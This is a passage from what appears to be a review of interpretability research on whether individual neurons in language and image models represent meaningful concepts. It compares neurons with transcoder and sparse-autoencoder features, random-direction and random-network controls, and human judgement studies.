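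Neurons also rarely responded most strongly to very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 two-word phrases and looked for the unit that best indicated each one. For 75.6 per cent of phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase. For neurons in dense models the figure was close to zero, even though their activations predicted the phrases almost perfectly by the usual statistical measure. They scored well on that measure because a neuron can respond to a phrase but respond more strongly to something else. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts with many more neurons, the figure was 20.1 per cent. This fits Cammarata's view that neurons cover finer concepts when a network has more neurons, but it also means that a neuron's main function can be much broader than the concept a researcher is looking for.

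All of these results depend on the texts that the researchers use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt. A description that works on ordinary web text could fail on these inputs, which matter because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

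### What a neuron adds

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still have the same effect each time. In a transformer, an MLP neuron adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) translated these contributions into words and checked the interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

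One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" when it fires in two different prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the Gospel of John. An earlier automated description of when this neuron fires does not explain why it fires in both.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most other layers. Researchers usually had to change a large number of neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, so facts did involve many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

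The 1 per cent figure measures how often a single contribution contains two unrelated concepts, so a neuron that fires on ten unrelated topics can still pass if it adds something coherent each time. The "John" neuron passes because Shone and Dunlap count a name as a concept. The shared name may be what matters for predicting the next word, although someone who cares about meaning might object that a hacking tool and an evangelist have only a word in common, like the two senses of "bank".

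The figure is also compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent. He asks whether the inputs that activate a pole share one theme, while Shone and Dunlap ask whether the output has one. Gerstner and Schütze found that a neuron's input and output vectors can differ, so a neuron can meet one criterion without meeting the other.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used such labels to detect harmful text and steer a model's behaviour. They chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the model's activations, without further training. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the activations steered the model about as well as trained methods did. The labels therefore carry real information about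 what the model does, although a single neuron often captures a category less completely than a classifier that uses many neurons.

### Learned features that turn out to be neurons

Researchers train transcoders to get units with clearer meanings than neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are neurons after all.

To compare the two, they first had to say which direction a gated neuron responds to. If w_gate and w_up are its two input vectors, the neuron's activation is

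a = SiLU(g) · u, where g = ⟨w_gate, x⟩ and u = ⟨w_up, x⟩.

SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU that is close to g when g is large. For strong activations, we therefore have

a ≈ gu = ¼[(u + g)² − (u − g)²].

If g and u are both large and positive, the first square dominates and the neuron responds mainly to the direction w_up + w_gate. If u is negative instead, the second square dominates and the neuron responds mainly to w_up − w_gate. Each sign of the activation therefore has a single input direction, at least when the neuron is strongly active, which makes alignment somewhat easier to define for gated neurons.

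Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both have a high cosine similarity with those of a single neuron. The cut-off was 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the comparison. In 13 open-source transcoders, these features formed a separate cluster. They were rare in early layers but accounted for about half of all feature activations in late ones. In the Gemma 3 family, their share of late-layer activations rose from 57.9 per cent in the 1-billion-parameter model to 82.8 per cent in the 27-billion-parameter model.

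They also trained transcoders from different random starts. In one with about 32,000 features, 8,100 were neuron features, and 7,600 of these (94 per cent) had a close match in a second run, compared with only about 9 per cent of the remaining features. Features that depend on the transcoder's random start are unlikely to be part of the language model, even if people can interpret them. This is a problem for the view that transcoders uncover the model's true features, although the other features captured many concepts people could recognise.

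Keeping only the strongest neurons and adding a small trained correction to the layer's output also preserved the model's predictions better than replacing the layer with a transcoder, although the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what the transcoder learned therefore made little difference to the model's behaviour, as Braun and colleagues had found for autoencoders.

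These results weaken the case for replacing neurons with a learned dictionary, because a large part of the dictionary consists of those same neurons. They don't show that neurons have clear meanings, however. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, so a sparse network that learns to imitate the layer can be expected to rediscover the neurons even if each one responds to a jumble of unrelated inputs.

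### Overlap outside the neurons

Some of the disagreement may be about where to look for superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream but not among the neurons. She reasons that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit, and that compression is needed much more in the residual stream. She also notes that when VPD was used to split a model's weights into components, the MLP layers had fewer active components than neurons.

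The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the model's roughly 459,000 neurons all write to it. At most 4,096 vectors can be mutually perpendicular in that space, so the neurons' output vectors can't all be perpendicular, even if each neuron represents exactly one concept.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, take the more traditional view that neurons are polysemantic, with each activation contributing to several features in ways that depend on the context. They wrote before the Goodfire papers, but their main concern would remain even if every neuron represented a single feature. All components pass information through the crowded residual stream, so two components can have a strong connection in the weights even if they are never active together. These interference weights make a connection look functional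 when it is not. The researchers' group had already found that many connections between features in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens.

Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the problem of interference weights by tracing the connections that are active on particular inputs, but the resulting explanations cover only those inputs.

### The theorems remain untested

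Nearly all the 2026 studies measure networks after training, whereas the alignment theorems describe how neurons come to align with features during training. In the theorems of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Wen and Li, a neuron's random starting weights slightly favour one feature, and a threshold lets that preference grow. None of the studies compares a neuron's starting weights with the concept it later represents, so a readable neuron could have become readable in some other way.

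The networks also differ from those in the proofs. In the formula above, the gated neurons in these language models have no bias term, so anything that works like a rising threshold would have to come from the gate. Shabalin and Piotrowski report cosines between neurons and transcoder features. Training produces both, so a high cosine between them is not evidence that either matches a feature of the data.

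Cammarata's account of recursive generalization comes closest to a claim about training, because it describes how neurons change over time. Both sparse coding proofs assume that features occur independently. Under that assumption, the random start limits which features a neuron can acquire, so a neuron that begins with "iy" should not move on to "do it yourself". This seems to conflict with Cammarata's account, but the two features are not independent, since people who write "diy" often write the full phrase nearby. Without independence, the growth rule in Wen and Li's first stage pulls a neuron towards features that tend to occur together. One might therefore expect the same mechanism to spread a neuron gradually to related concepts on more realistic data, though nobody has proved it.

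Researchers could test this by saving a network's starting weights, training it, using labelled examples to find directions for a set of concepts, and checking whether the neurons that came to represent each concept had an unusually large correlation with it at the start. This is straightforward in the first layer of an image classifier because the inputs are fixed. It is harder in deeper layers because the directions for a concept change while the layers below are still learning. Repeating the training from several random starts would also help distinguish accidental groupings of concepts, which should change from run to run, from groupings of related concepts, which should recur.

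## When a direction counts as meaningful

In the theorems, a feature M_j is meaningful by definition, because the data model uses it to build the inputs. Nobody has a list of the features that generate photographs or text, so researchers who say that a trained neuron represents dogs or song titles have to check that the label fits and that they could not label an arbitrary direction equally well.

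Human concepts are also less exact than ground-truth features. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) notes that many everyday categories have no necessary and sufficient conditions, and so measures interpretability by people's judgements. A cosine with M_j can be computed without those judgements. "Dog" may correspond to many features, and people may have no word for some features.

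### Random directions

If neurons have a special status, a random combination of them should be harder to interpret than a single one. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no such difference. They recorded a layer's activations φ(x) for images that the network had not seen in training, then selected the images with the largest values of ⟨φ(x), v⟩, where v is a direction in the layer's activation space. These are the images that most activate a single neuron if v lies along its axis, or an arbitrary mixture of neurons if v is random. For both handwritten digits and photographs, the top images for a random v looked about as closely related as those for a neuron, though the researchers judged this by eye, without a score. They suggested that meaning lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons.

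Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a count instead. They assembled images in which more than 1,000 concepts had labels, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they found the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent, and compared these with the regions labelled for each concept:

overlap = area in both regions / area in at least one of them.

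A neuron counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if their overlap exceeds 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its neurons detect.

Bau and colleagues then randomly rotated the activations of the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The number of detected concepts fell by 80 per cent, although rotation destroys no information. The network could still use the rotated activations. In a longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), retraining the later layers gave an accuracy of 51.7 per cent with the rotated activations and 51.9 per cent with the original ones.

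A made-up example shows how both results can be right. Suppose there are 5,000 equally common concepts, each image shows one of them, and each neuron fires on exactly one concept with the same strength. A random direction's response to an image is then its weight on the neuron for that image's concept. Its top images look consistent because they all show the concept whose neuron has the largest weight. But the top 0.5 per cent of images cover 25 concepts, so the overlap with each is 0.04, which is too low to count. A single neuron has an overlap of 1 with its concept. The 2013 test would therefore show no difference between neurons and random directions, even in a layer with perfect single-neuron alignment.

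In one case from the longer study, the top images for a random combination of neurons suggested that it consistently detected heads, but across the whole data set it overlapped with heads less than the best single neuron did.

The rotation test is good evidence that AlexNet's neurons are not just arbitrary directions in a shared subspace. It is weaker evidence that each neuron has one clear meaning, because an overlap of 0.04 is a low threshold. If a concept covers 1 per cent of the image area, a neuron passes when about 12 per cent of its most active region lies inside the concept. The test can also miss concepts that have no label in the collection. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, human raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, where the collection had few suitable words for simple colours and textures,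 they accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels and 82 per cent of those written by people.

A network's accuracy doesn't show how well its neurons align with meaningful features either. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which standardises activations during training, accuracy rose from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but the number of detected concepts fell markedly. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network's axes to rotate during training.

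Random directions are still a useful control in language models, and Tigges and colleagues included them in their study of neurons. But a neuron can be more meaningful than a random direction without being the most meaningful direction available. Under superposition, the meaningful directions are specific combinations of neurons, which a random rotation is very unlikely to produce.

### Random networks

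Another control applies the same interpretability method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a hypothesis test. Researchers randomise the network's weights many times, apply the method to each version, and count how often a random version scores at least as well as the trained network. If the trained network were no different from 99 random ones, it would have a 1 per cent chance of scoring highest.

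*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied such a control to sparse autoencoders, using trained and randomised versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream had dimensions, with 32 latents active at a time. For 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, a language model described each one from text that activated it, then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had really activated the latent.

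In many settings, descriptions of latents from random networks scored about as well as descriptions of latents from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest model and narrower in the largest. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, which gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector as input.

The sparse coding model suggests why. If an input is x = Mz, a random weight matrix W turns it into

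Wx = (WM)z.

The result is still a sparse sum with the same coefficients z, but the feature directions are now the columns of WM. An autoencoder may find these columns even though W is random. Heap and colleagues make this argument, and their toy experiments also suggest that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

However, latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models tended to stay tied to one token or a few. A description such as "the word *river*" is easy to write and check, so latents can get a high average score without representing anything more abstract. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter summarised researchers' replies as saying that the results were valid but partly explained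 by the automated scoring. The commenter was also not surprised that autoencoders learn features of the data instead of the model.

Methods that don't train a dictionary can give a different result. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's own dimensions. The average score was 0.80 for the trained version of Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.61 for a random one. In random versions of the models, none of 175 features reached the cut-off of 0.75 in Qwen or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B. These results are compatible with those of Heap and colleagues because an autoencoder can adapt its directions to a random network, while the network's own axes are fixed.

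Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. They first used artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder types explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost no features; one found only three with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other types 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

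They then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B and forced each latent's output direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The average interpretability score was 0.88, against 0.90 without the restriction. However, the restricted directions can still align with features much more closely than random directions would. A direction that starts perpendicular to a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, while two random directions in the model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude.

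The restriction also left the latents' input weights free to train, and these determine what activates a latent. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the input weights at random values, only about 30 per cent of latents scored above 0.7. Their experiments therefore show that a good score does not prove a latent's output direction is meaningful, but not that latents with random input weights are as readable as those with trained ones.

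Other tests distinguish trained autoencoders from random or untrained ones more clearly. Makelov and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, studied the circuit a model uses to decide which person in a sentence receives something. Autoencoders with frozen random output directions controlled this circuit much less well than trained ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found that scores based on matching latents to human-labelled concepts fell sharply for untrained autoencoders, while two monosemanticity scores hardly changed.

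A random control can also narrow a claim without refuting it. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an autoencoder to detect the effects of fine-tuning. It found real effects, but one set of random directions worked as well, so detecting them did not require learned features.

### Human judges

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used people's judgements of images to compare neurons with learned directions. They recruited 481 participants and studied 80 neurons from each of the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction, nine contrasting images and two new ones. They had to choose the new image that belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

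For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most. They approximated the whole layer's activations on these images as sums of ten directions, with no negative numbers allowed, and compared the neuron with the direction that was most often the strongest.

| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original contrast images | 78.8% | 83.5% |
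| ResNet50, contrast images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, contrast images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment corrected a flaw in the first. If the contrasting images all show monkeys and only one of the new images shows a monkey, a participant can rule that image out without noticing the pattern that activates the neuron. Colin and colleagues therefore chose contrasting images from the same or similar categories, and the advantage of the learned directions over neurons grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points. Assuming participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in about 70 per cent of trials with learned directions and 52 per cent with neurons.

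In both networks, learned directions became easier to recognise in deeper layers, while neurons showed no significant trend. The learned directions were also far from single neurons. Their average score was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, on a scale from 0 for a direction spread evenly over all neurons in a layer to 1 for a direction along one neuron's axis. In a layer of 256 neurons, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40. Colin and colleagues first took ResNet50's lower score as evidence of greater superposition, but in the abstract of the 2026 version they say only that ResNet50's representations are potentially more superposed.

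These results are compatible with the rotation test, since neurons can be more interpretable than random directions but less interpretable than well-chosen ones. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey et al. (2025) similarly found that AlexNet's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, were more interpretable than its neurons.

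Colin and colleagues fitted a separate dictionary for each neuron, using the images that activated it most strongly, so their study does not show how well a single dictionary would describe a whole layer. They also did not test random directions, which matters because the example images came from near the top of each unit's range, where even a random direction can look consistent.

### Descriptions that change with the data

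A label can fit every example a researcher has seen and still fail on other data. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated each neuron in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to those about the meaning of songs. In one set of sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples described historical events introduced by a date. In novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases.

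The researchers then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of those made up of random sentences. The average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four data sets.

The equal results for neurons and random directions provide little evidence about the neurons in the alignment theorems, because Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of BERT's final output vector, which are not a privileged basis. The more general warning is that a direction's meaning can change between data sets.

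"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" reports that the sentences furthest along a direction in BERT's activation space can share one pattern in one data set and a different pattern in another. The paper attributes this partly to how sentences are arranged in that space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the furthest ones in any direction tend to have something in common, even if the direction has no consistent meaning. Each data set also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences in another data set lie in a different neighbourhood and share something else.

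Some directions kept a meaning across data sets. For each pair of neuron and word, the researchers sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Chance alone would produce this pattern in 1.7 per cent of pairs in a given data set. It appeared in 23 to 30 per cent of pairs in each data set, but in only 1.9 per cent in all four. If the four data sets were independent, chance would produce the pattern in all four for about one pair in 13 million. Some meanings therefore hold across all four, but they are much rarer than the results from a single data set suggest.

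In November 2026, testingthewaters raised the same concern about Goodfire's neuron descriptions, arguing that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. testingthewaters suggested testing the descriptions on text such as system prompts and "glitch tokens", rare tokens that can make a model behave strangely, but did not show that the descriptions fail on such text.

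### Which tests the theorems would pass

A neuron that satisfies Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion should pass the rotation test if its feature has a label, because the neuron fires mainly on that feature, while a random combination of such neurons mixes many features. The neuron's cosine with its feature is also far larger than an untrained neuron's.

The autoencoder theorem of Chen and colleagues does not distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. If the activations WMz of a random layer meet the theorem's conditions, the autoencoder recovers the columns of WM just as it would recover learned features.

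The theorems don't address whether people would recognise the features, because the proofs depend on how the features are arranged and how often they occur. Suppose someone built the four-pixel patches from (M_1 + M_2)/√2 and (M_1 − M_2)/√2 instead of from the vertical and horizontal edges. The first pattern has a bright top left pixel, a dark bottom right pixel and zeros elsewhere. A neuron aligned with it would have a cosine near 1 with a ground-truth feature, but a judge looking for edges would call the neuron a mixture of two.

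A neuron's weights stay fixed when the test data changes, so its cosine with M_j stays the same. Its responses may still change, as they can under attacks that exploit the dense mixture. If new inputs contain patterns outside the assumed features, the theorems do not predict how the neuron will respond.
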